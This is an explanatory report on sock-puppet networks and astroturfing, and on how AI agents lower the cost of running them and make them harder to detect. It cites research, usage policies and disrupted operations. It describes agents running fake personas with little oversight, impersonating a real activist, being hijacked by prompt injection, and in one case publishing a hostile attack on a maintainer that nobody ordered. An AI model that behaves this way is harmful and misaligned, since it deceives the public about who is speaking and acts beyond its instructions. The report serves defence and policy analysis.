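# Keeping AI agents out of sock-puppet networks and astroturfing campaigns

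## How covert online campaigns work and what AI agents change

A covert online campaign is an organised attempt to sway people through social media accounts that hide who controls them. Researchers call it an influence operation when the aim is to shift opinion or a political outcome. The basic tool is the sock puppet, an account that appears to belong to an independent person but is secretly controlled by someone else. Each sock puppet has a persona, with an invented name, picture, biography, opinions and habits. Astroturfing is the use of such accounts to make a directed or paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. The name is a pun on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Social media platforms use a broader term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them or how many independent people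 they represent. Synthetic consensus is the false impression that many independent people agree.

Covert online campaigns used to need an office full of staff. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, greatly reduced the work of writing. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser, carrying out many steps towards a goal. It can take over much of the remaining work.

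### One campaign, stage by stage

Suppose a company owns several hundred holiday flats in a British city, and the council plans to cap short lets. The company hires a marketing firm to make it look as though ordinary residents oppose the cap. The firm is the campaign runner, the party that directs the campaign, and it wants 200 personas. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) splits online operations into ten phases, but five stages are enough to describe this one.

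The best-documented case of doing all this by hand is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that US prosecutors charged in 2018 with interfering in American politics. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* alleges that the company had hundreds of employees, with departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance, and that more than 80 people worked on the American project by July 2016.

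The marketing firm first has to work out which residents might be persuaded, where they talk and what already annoys them. According to the indictment, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reprints in full, the agency's staff tracked the size, posting frequency and engagement of American political groups. Two employees toured the United States for three weeks. Others, posing as Americans, learned from a Texas activist that they should concentrate on "purple states", where either party might win. A language model can summarise what the city's residents are saying if somebody collects their posts, and an agent can collect the posts as well.

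The operators then create personas and open accounts for them. Most platforms require a new user to enter a code texted to a working phone number, and a grey market sells these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price over a year at $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. At those prices, 200 verifications cost about $20 in the UK and nearly $1,000 in Japan. Some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The Russian agency also rented servers in the US to hide its location and used the stolen identities of real Americans. A language model can write 200 biographies for almost nothing, and an agent can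 in principle fill in the forms and keep the profiles active, but neither lowers the price of phone verification.

Covert campaigns used to need staff mainly for posting. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports on Russian troll farms to estimate wages of roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Each post therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. If the firm's 200 personas each post five times a day for 30 days, they need 30,000 posts. At troll-farm rates, that would cost about $13,200 and take between 8 and 38 people working full time for the month. At British wages, it would cost far more. Musser estimated that text from a language model, at 2023 prices, would cost $0.0006 to $0.024 a post, or $18 to $720 for all 30,000.

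The firm then amplifies its posts so that more people see them. The Russian agency used a main account to publish material and auxiliary accounts to link to it and repost it, and it spent thousands of dollars a month on advertisements. Firms can also buy engagement. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 estimate that about ten euros buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. Bought comments tend to be generic, but agents can have one "resident" answer another in context and reply to real people who join in.

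In the last stage, operators adjust the campaign as some posts get little response, some residents become suspicious, and the platform removes accounts. At the Russian agency, managers read reports on each page's performance and reviewed posts to check that they sounded American. One reviewer told the specialist running a group called "Secured Borders" to criticise Hillary Clinton more. After Facebook disclosed the agency's advertising in September 2017, an employee wrote to a relative about "covering tracks" with colleagues. This work required people who could read results, decide what to change and tell others to change it. By September 2016, the agency's monthly budget request for its wider project, which also covered Russia and other countries, had passed $1.25 million.

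### Cheap text first, then actions and memory

The saving on text was never as large as the price per post suggests, because somebody had to check the drafts. Musser modelled a team in which a model writes and a person approves. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *α* how many times faster that person can generate and review a draft than write one, *c* the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. The team is cheaper than a human writer when

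(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

Since *c* is tiny compared with wages, this simplifies to roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model pays for itself once one draft in four is usable. Musser also estimated the break-even point at about 25%, with savings on content of up to 70% for a very reliable model. In 2023 he thought pure automation unlikely for most campaigns. He also warned that writing might not be the main expense, since a campaign must maintain its accounts and find channels for its material. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) covers more than wages, including who could afford a campaign and tactics, such as personalised messages, that had been too expensive to use widely.

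AI agents can do some of the work that Musser left out. In *Sleeper Social Bots*, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) built simple agents on a private server running Mastodon, a social network that resembles Twitter. Each bot had a 100-word persona. It read the last 30 or so posts and any notifications, reviewed earlier conversations in a "think" step, and then posted, replied, liked or followed. If it had nothing to add, it went back to reading. These bots could hold a conversation and remember it, while older bots repeated set phrases on a single topic and could be spotted by anyone who scrolled through their history. The researchers still wrote the personas and chose the five falsehoods for the bots to spread, as the person running a campaign would.

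An agent with memory can also continue a campaign across sessions. In one operation described in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), files of standing instructions let a shared agent keep producing material without a person directing each session.

The remaining task is coordination, for which the Russian agency needed managers and shift rotas. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, all of them language models. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and nobody told them how to coordinate. In one version they knew only the goal. In another they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In a third they met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed their results and settled on a strategy. When the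 agents knew their teammates, they followed and reposted each other more and their messages grew more alike, almost to the level of the groups that deliberated.

The study used a toy network, with three runs of each version and no human audience, so it doesn't show whether such a campaign would persuade anyone. It does suggest that the marketing firm could give its agents a goal and a list of names and skip most of the management. The result is also somewhat encouraging for platforms, because the agents produced more coordination signals as they became better organised. These signals, such as matching messages and synchronised reposts, are similarities between accounts that independent users would rarely show. However, the agents had no instruction to hide their coordination, and a real campaign runner would give them one.

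### The malicious AI swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, gave a name to the fully developed version. By their definition, a malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that:

1. maintains persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses;
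4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can deploy across platforms.

Older coordinated campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. The second and third properties are the biggest change, because detectors have mostly looked for accounts that behave too much alike. The fourth, little human oversight, removes the need for an office full of staff. A marketing firm that pastes model-written posts into a scheduling tool gets its text cheaply but isn't running a swarm. Even with capable agents, it wouldn't meet the fourth condition if its staff approved every post. Several of the operations that Anthropic describes were mixed in this way, with a model working inside a newsroom that people edited. Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from projections, and their description of one adversary running thousands of adaptive personas is a projection.

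### Three ways an agent ends up in a campaign

In the simplest case, someone instructs an agent to take part in a campaign. The marketing firm tells it to pose as 200 residents, or splits the job into tasks that each look harmless. The person giving the instructions is the wrongdoer, and the instructions may be evidence.

Campaign operators can also hijack an agent that someone else runs. Suppose a local café uses an agent to run its social media page. An outsider might steal the account's credentials, or plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads and then follows (prompt injection). Account theft is an old tactic. Nimmo and Hutchins describe operators who persuade a page's administrators to add them, then remove the original administrators, and others who break into third-party apps to reach high-profile accounts. An agent with permission to post gives operators a similar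 way in. The café's account is useful to them because it has a real history and a real owner and will pass checks that a new sock puppet would fail, but banning the owner for what the hijacked account posts would punish a victim.

The third route doesn't require anyone to intend deception. The flat company might ask its agent only to "build support for our position", or a start-up might ask for help to "get our product noticed". An agent that pursues such a goal hard enough could start inventing supporters. Because the request itself is unobjectionable, the safeguard has to catch that step in the middle of the task.

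In the closest public case, an AI agent publicly attacked someone but used no fake supporters. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a Python charting library, rejected code from an agent instructed to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator, who remains anonymous, claimed to have given little more than "five to ten word replies". If the explanation Shambaugh thinks most likely is right, an agent with a harmless task took a hostile public action that nobody ordered. The case is not evidence that an agent would also invent supporters.

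### Who can step in, and where

Four kinds of organisation stand between a campaign runner and the public. The developer trains the AI model and sets the rules for its use. A business may deploy the model as an agent, for instance inside marketing software. The platform hosts the accounts. Identity providers, such as phone companies and document-checking services, vouch for who is behind them. Some identity schemes aim to provide proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a distinct human without necessarily revealing which one.

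| Stage | Developer | Business deploying the agent | Platform | Identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an audience | Train the model to refuse covert targeting | Ask who the customer is and what the work is for | Limit bulk collection of posts | Little role |
| Creating personas and accounts | Refuse to invent "residents" | Block the agent from opening accounts | Check new sign-ups | Limit credentials per person |
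| Posting | Spot batches of deceptive text | Require a person's approval | Cap posting rates, label automated accounts | Little role |
| Amplifying | Notice one user running many personas | Tie each agent to the client's own named account | Look for coordination signals | Show whether accounts belong to distinct people |
| Adjusting | Ban the user and watch for a return | Cut off access and keep logs | Remove accounts and look for replacements | Make replacement identities harder to get |

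Anthropic reports that it may see an operation while its makers are planning it and writing the material, but cannot see it once it goes live. A social media site usually sees only the later stage. Catching a campaign early can keep it at the bottom of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Developers rely partly on their models refusing to help with campaigns, and testers measure this by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. To find out what the model could do if it did not refuse, testers use a helpful-only model, a version with reduced safety training.

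Nimmo and Hutchins argue that breaking any one link can disrupt at least part of an operation, and that no single team sees all of it. AI agents can make the whole operation even harder to see. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on models from several providers, and its operator said no one company had the full picture. A campaign runner can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. If the marketing firm runs one on its own machines, the first two columns of the table are empty, and the platform and the identity provider have to catch the 200 fake residents by themselves.

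## Which campaigns count as coordinated and inauthentic

To remove the marketing firm's 200 fake residents, a platform needs a rule that doesn't also catch the real residents who dislike the cap. Both groups may make the same arguments in the same week, in similar words. They differ in who controls the accounts and what readers believe about who controls them.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as "the use of multiple assets, working in concert to engage in inauthentic behavior", with fake accounts central to the operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes that wording and explains that inauthentic behaviour includes misrepresenting an identity and artificially amplifying content. A campaign can involve one of these deceptions without the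 other.

### Control, identity, number and purpose

Common control or direction means that one person or organisation operates the accounts or tells their operators what to do. The firm's 200 personas clearly qualify, as would 200 students paid to post from their own phones. Agents make this slightly less clear because they can work out the details among themselves, as Orlando and colleagues found, but they are still under common direction if one party gives them the goal.

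Similar behaviour doesn't prove common control, because users who share an identity or an emotion can converge on the same hashtag with nobody directing them. Di Marco and colleagues use "coordinated behaviour" for suspicious or exceptional similarity between users' actions, whether or not the users are authentic. They studied 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users about the 2019 UK general election, and treated accounts linked by the top 1% of similarity scores as coordinated. They avoided calling those accounts inauthentic because they could not establish that from the data.

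Deception about identity means misleading readers about who is speaking, for example by inventing a nurse or a news site. Hidden sponsorship is a milder version, in which a real person posts under their own name but readers don't know that a company is paying for the post.

Deception about number or independence gives readers a false idea of how many people hold a view or whether they reached it separately. It doesn't require false biographies, since 200 accounts with blank profiles run by one person can still look like 200 people. Suppose 300 real residents comment on the council's page and 180 of them (60%) support the cap. If the firm's personas add 200 comments against it, 64% of the comments will oppose the cap, and even a councillor who reads them all carefully will wrongly conclude that most of the city opposes it.

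A campaign's purpose doesn't determine whether it is coordinated and inauthentic. A ring of fake reviewers promoting a shop aims to increase sales rather than influence public opinion or politics, so it isn't an influence operation, but it is still coordinated and inauthentic. A respectable purpose doesn't remove the deception. The University of Zurich researchers who ran AI-written accounts under invented identities on Reddit wanted to learn about persuasion, but they still misled the people they argued with.

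A workable test is whether a campaign is under common control or direction and deceives people about the identity, number or independence of its participants. The campaign's purpose affects how serious it is and which rules apply.

### Why accurate posts can still deceive

Even if the 200 fake residents posted only accurate figures from the council's own reports, they would still mislead readers about how many of their neighbours oppose the cap. Conversely, a real resident who mistakenly says that the cap will double local taxes is spreading misinformation, but she isn't deceiving anyone about who she is.

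OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website published copied and misattributed academic work alongside a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. Copied scholarship may be sound, but the operators lied about who had written it and about their own Russian origins.

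Several other activities look similar from the outside:

| Activity | How it differs | What would make it coordinated and inauthentic |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A real person can be sincerely wrong | One party spreads the claim through many supposed strangers |
| Spam | It is unwanted bulk material and may make no pretence of public support | The bulk accounts pose as separate satisfied customers |
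| Open advocacy | Readers know which group is behind the message | The group hides its role or inflates its support |
| Pseudonymity | The author hides a legal name but remains one voice | The author adds further pseudonyms that agree with one another |
| Labelled automation | Readers know that software is posting | The accounts claim to be people, or one owner's bots pass for many owners' |

The last row matters more as agents become common. Readers can learn from a label that an account is automated, but not that the same owner runs 500 others.

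### How the companies word their rules

An early policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forbade users to "engage in coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". Later versions spread the restrictions across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a single section on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity, whether political or commercial, which took effect on 12 November.

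The current text of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes close to the test above. It prohibits fake personas, accounts, outlets and organisations that mislead people about where a message comes from, "how widely a view is held", or whether they are dealing with a human. It also prohibits:

- concealing who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials;
- distributing content through supposedly independent outlets to hide a common source;
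- planting such content where search engines and AI systems look for answers;
- building or selling tools for any of this.

Anthropic's usage policy covers disinformation and fake personas in one section and spam under fraud. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples for agents, including artificial likes and comments, manipulated polls, and multiple accounts created to evade detection. Users are responsible for what their agents do, so the flat company would have broken Anthropic's rules even if its agent had invented supporters without being asked to.

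OpenAI's rules rely more on scale. Its November 2025 *Usage policies* prohibit deceit, spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Prohibited uses include fake endorsements, fake voter letters, "other astroturfed activity", and messages tailored to different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message before it is sent.

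A candidate who uses ChatGPT to write such messages and signs them with her own name would therefore break OpenAI's rule without deceiving anyone. Anthropic is more permissive. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists campaign content among the legitimate requests that Anthropic expects its models to help with. The trade journalist Rijo reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) that the November policy also dropped an earlier ban on personalised campaign targeting. Rijo adds that the high-risk list no longer includes automatically generated content for outside readers, which previously required human review and an AI disclosure. Chatbots and agents that talk directly to the public must still disclose that they are AI.

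The flat company's campaign does not fit neatly into OpenAI's scheme. A council's cap on short lets is not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, so OpenAI would have to rely on its bans on lobbying and deceit to prohibit the campaign.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. In it, OpenAI promised not to allow them to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for eroding participation in civic processes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found these red-line principles unchanged. He also found a new note that a model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so an agent that refuses to post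 fake comments shouldn't hand the job to another agent. But the red line is broad, so the model has to work out when a group of accounts amounts to manipulation.

Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI tools focused on identity, prohibiting deceptive impersonation and passing off generated content as solely human work in order to deceive. X's 2023 platform rules banned artificial amplification but allowed pseudonyms, open coordination in support of a cause, and several accounts with distinct purposes. Meta's definition centres on fake accounts, so it fits the 200 invented residents perfectly but fits the 200 paid students badly, because their accounts are real. Anthropic's ban on hidden sponsorship would cover the students if the payment were secret.

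### Hard cases for an agent

An agent usually has less evidence than an investigator. It can see its instructions, the accounts it has access to and whatever is public, but not a contract between an agency and its client or another agent that the same owner runs elsewhere.

#### Volunteers posting supplied text

A housing charity sends 500 supporters a paragraph about the cap and asks them to post it. The charity directs the effort, and the posts will be almost identical. But 500 real people each chose to post under their own name, so the number of posts reflects real support. Readers may think the supporters wrote the words themselves, but this is a small deception at most, and the charity could remove it by publishing the appeal on its website. If the charity paid the supporters and told them not to mention the payment, it would be hiding sponsorship.

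An agent asked to draft the paragraph would need to know whether the recipients are real people, whether they can decline, and whether anyone is paying them. The last two may be clear from the request. The agent could look for a public appeal, but it usually cannot check that a mailing list contains 500 people rather than 500 addresses belonging to the charity.

#### Fifty "spontaneous" posts for a shop

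An agency wants 50 posts in different voices, each written as unprompted praise from a different bakery customer. This is astroturfing because the customers are invented and all the posts come from one agency. That is true even if the bread is excellent and the bakery has 50 real customers who would say so.

The agent can probably recognise a coordinated inauthentic campaign when the whole request arrives at once. It should still find out where the posts will appear and under whose names, because similar requests can be legitimate. A bakery may want 50 variations of a post for its own account, and a software company may want invented reviews to test a filter. If the agent asks, the client may lie, or may call the job a simulation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's updated Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even then, unless it has explicit instructions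 otherwise.

The agency could also ask for one cheerful bakery post in each of 50 separate sessions. Each request would be harmless by itself, and an agent with no memory of the others could not know it was part of a campaign. The developer might notice the pattern if it looked at all the sessions on the customer's account.

#### An activist with two accounts

A nurse campaigns against a hospital closure under her own name. She also describes conditions on her ward from a pseudonymous account, because she is afraid of losing her job. This is ordinary pseudonymity. If the second account starts replying to the first as "another nurse who agrees", it becomes a sock puppet, because it makes one person look like two.

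An agent that manages both accounts knows that they share an owner and can tell when it is about to make one support the other. If the owner runs the second account by hand, the agent may never learn that it exists. Requiring her to link the accounts publicly would solve that problem, but she could lose her job as a result. It makes more sense to restrict how the accounts interact than to forbid her to have two.

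#### Thousands of personal agents with one opinion

Suppose 5,000 residents each tell a personal agent to object to the cap. Many of the agents run on the same model, so the council receives thousands of similar messages within an hour. A detector might take them for a bot network. But if every resident holds the view and chose to send the message, the number of messages accurately reflects the number of objectors, and nobody is directing the group.

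That could change without any resident noticing. The company that supplies the agents might set them to favour one side, or an outsider might plant an instruction on a page they all read. An agent might also infer its owner's opinion from a vague request to "deal with the council", and so credit a real person with an opinion they may not hold.

Each agent can check what its owner said and whether the owner approved the message, but not why thousands of others are sending the same thing. It may also fail to recognise a planted instruction. The agent should confirm the opinion with its owner, then post openly on the owner's behalf. This keeps invented opinions out of the count, but it would not reveal a supplier that had been steering the owners' drafts.

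#### Moltbook, a network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site resembling Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post while people watch. It can still be unclear who is behind an account, because one owner may run many agents and people may pose as agents.

If one person controls 300 agents that all agree on something, a reader who takes this for a trend among agents has been misled about how many independent parties hold that view. A person who poses as an agent misleads readers about identity, as a bot does when it poses as a person. Anthropic's examples mention bots that claim to be human but not humans who claim to be bots, though its wider language about misleading people over a message's origin would cover both. Neither practice would be deceptive if the site told readers plainly that owners may enter whole teams of agents and write posts themselves.

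An agent in an online discussion knows its own instructions and perhaps who owns it. To judge an apparent consensus among the other accounts, it would need to know how many separate owners they have and which posts were written by people, and it can't reliably tell either from the text. The site's operator could learn more from registration records, but even those wouldn't show that one owner had signed up under several identities.

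### The free-expression objection

Broad definitions can include much ordinary political activity. Supporters share slogans, dissidents use false names, and small groups without staff rely on software to reach people. A ban on mass messaging restricts a volunteer group more than a party that can hire writers. Governments also have an obvious interest in dismissing real protesters as fake.

Anthropic narrowed its blanket restriction on lobbying and campaign content in its *Usage policy update* (2025) because the rule had limited policy research, civic education and political writing.

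A lot of legitimate speech is at stake. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. If an automatic filter caught every violation and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other political conversations, it would flag 20 conversations correctly and about 575 wrongly in every million. The real share of covert campaign work could be higher, since the figures leave out business customers and commercial astroturfing, but a filter would still need to be very accurate before it was allowed to ban people by itself.

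Enforcement adds to the worry. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation and now reserves the right to act when it suspects one. The company also added warnings and limits to its list of responses, so a user suspected by mistake won't necessarily lose access, but this helps only if Anthropic uses those milder measures when it is unsure.

OpenAI says its limits on campaigning are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", and it still allows research, planning and help with speeches that a person will deliver. A rule based on scale, like OpenAI's, is also easier to apply, because an agent can usually see that someone wants thousands of messages but, as the hard cases show, often can't tell whether the senders are real. However, such a rule prohibits honest campaigning as well as dishonest campaigning.

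A rule against deception has less of that drawback. The flat company may oppose the cap as loudly as it likes in its own name, and so may every resident who agrees, but the company may not pose as 200 residents. Fake crowds also damage free expression, because they drown out real people and give officials a reason to ignore genuine comments.

This reply works well when one party poses as many people, but less well when a speaker hides an identity. A journalist in exile may take money from a donor whose name would put them both in danger, and a strict ban on concealed sponsorship would treat them like the marketing firm's client. Disclosure laws have the same problem. A developer can allow for it by acting firmly when one party poses as many, and by requiring more evidence of harm before acting against a single speaker who hides a name or a backer.

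## Campaigns in which AI agents have been caught

In July 2024 the US government broke up a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, many of them posing as Americans. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian state broadcaster RT developed the system and the Federal Security Service operated it. AI helped create the fictitious profiles, which the operators used to promote the Russian government's messages. AI had a larger role in a commercial network of about 100 personas that Anthropic exposed in 2025, where Claude helped decide how the accounts engaged with other people's posts.

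The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much of a campaign AI is running, and the work that people still have to do is a better one. In most of the cases companies have published since, a person decides what to say and a model writes it. In others, software or standing instructions move the work from one step to the next. In a few cases, which became public in September 2026, agents appear to have run and coordinated accounts with little human help.

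### Models that wrote the posts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, and one in Kenya is the closest match to the marketing firm and its 200 residents. A single operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags before opening Claude, which only wrote the posts in bulk and made them sound natural. In several sessions, the operator asked for the posts in a layout that could be copied all at once. The operator also used the same template for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

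The campaign that OpenAI calls "Trolling Stone" had more staff but used AI in much the same way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces it to users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere, who defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They generated articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets, then generated comments from supposed readers. Most of the comments replied to the operation's own articles. One set of instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account and for daily progress updates.

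In the "No Bell" case, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics, with edits from a manager. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, so they were starting to automate the running of accounts as well as the writing. The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments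 and cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. OpenAI has an interest in this subject, since it depends on data centres and a connected network was spreading false claims about ChatGPT. It acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and found no sign that either campaign had much effect on it.

The biggest operation in OpenAI's 2026 reports was also the most labour-intensive. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on the user's "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. According to these status reports, a single province had 300 operators, and there were similar teams elsewhere. The teams had tried open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own machines. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) received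 more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all these claims, and officials have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors. But if the staffing figures are even roughly right, the organisation still relied on many people despite having access to AI-generated text.

AI can also help manage a campaign's staff. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic says the operator also used it to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score staff articles, and recommend which employees to dismiss.

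### Models inside the workflow

A French digital advertising agency, LKM Company, automated more of the process. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites to the agency, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts posted comments to amplify the articles. The operator's system gave Claude real news stories and asked for slanted versions in a fixed format that software could publish automatically. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Its politics varied by country, which suggests that the agency worked for whoever paid. Anthropic could not identify the customers.

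In Bangladesh, one person used a script to do something similar in support of the Awami League, a party then out of power. Each run prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts. Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 runs. Other software turned the output into audio and video and queued the results on YouTube well in advance. Anthropic describes the operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight. However, it could run unattended partly because the model received the same kind of request each time and never had to make decisions, read replies or change course.

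The operator of a platform aimed at Malaysian voters used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform ran ordinary-looking activity on each account before using it in a campaign. It drew on census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

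Cases like this make it harder to tell how much AI is doing, because once a model has written the software, ordinary code can keep managing the accounts without it. Banning the operator from Claude stops further development and any step that still calls the model, such as rewriting news, but the finished dashboards may keep working.

Operators can also reduce their daily work by giving an agent standing instructions. Anthropic banned a user who had set up a Claude persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with a file that repeated the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The mission was a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, and Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front charity that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity. Claude drafted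 testimony for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and helped to profile 18 members of the European Parliament. According to Anthropic, Claude mostly produced documents and the operator funded a network that amplified them, so the 300 accounts were not 300 agents.

People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, shared an agent called "Viktor", the closest thing to an autonomous agent among Anthropic's nine cases. Its memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. The operators told it to pose as a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than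 30 contacts at once.

The same operation collected material from over 500 social media channels and analysed about 52,000 messages. It compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran and sorted its targets by details such as age, city and arrest history. An automated system ran groups of Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules.

Even so, the MEK operation had plenty of human supervision. A committee approved material, editors passed corrections to managers, and at least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media outlets. The agent did the work of several employees. It had persistent memory and worked on several platforms, which fits the definition from Schroeder and colleagues, but it didn't meet their criterion of minimal oversight.

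### Agents that opened and ran accounts

On 18 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on campaigns with far less human involvement. It found that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents from Chinese open-weight models and deployed hundreds of them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US officials described this as one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. Another summary, The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), more cautiously describes the agents as handling "nearly the entire process" and calls the campaigns relatively crude.

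Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. They shared popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts during the first half of 2026.

The two Israeli campaigns came from private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders used to work for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to autonomous agents built on DeepSeek, though only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts about the coming Israeli election, some for and some against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Sellek said the agents were not very successful. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research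 into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models.

That explanation may be true, but the campaign still reached real people, as did the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. "Every stage" is also too strong for at least this campaign, because IntelEye's agents took over purchased accounts instead of opening their own, and nine out of ten of those accounts were useless. Even a company whose agents could write any number of comments had trouble getting working accounts in bulk.

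#### How much other evidence confirms

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the newspaper's investigation, supports part of it. Every network disclosed in the report used generative AI in some form, though sometimes for little more than a profile picture. Meta also disrupted several networks that were experimenting with tools to automate the creation and distribution of AI-generated content, and it called this perhaps the most technically significant development it had seen. A year earlier, Meta had judged that AI was making campaigns cheaper and more efficient but that existing defences were holding up well. In 2026 it judged that the underlying dynamics had shifted.

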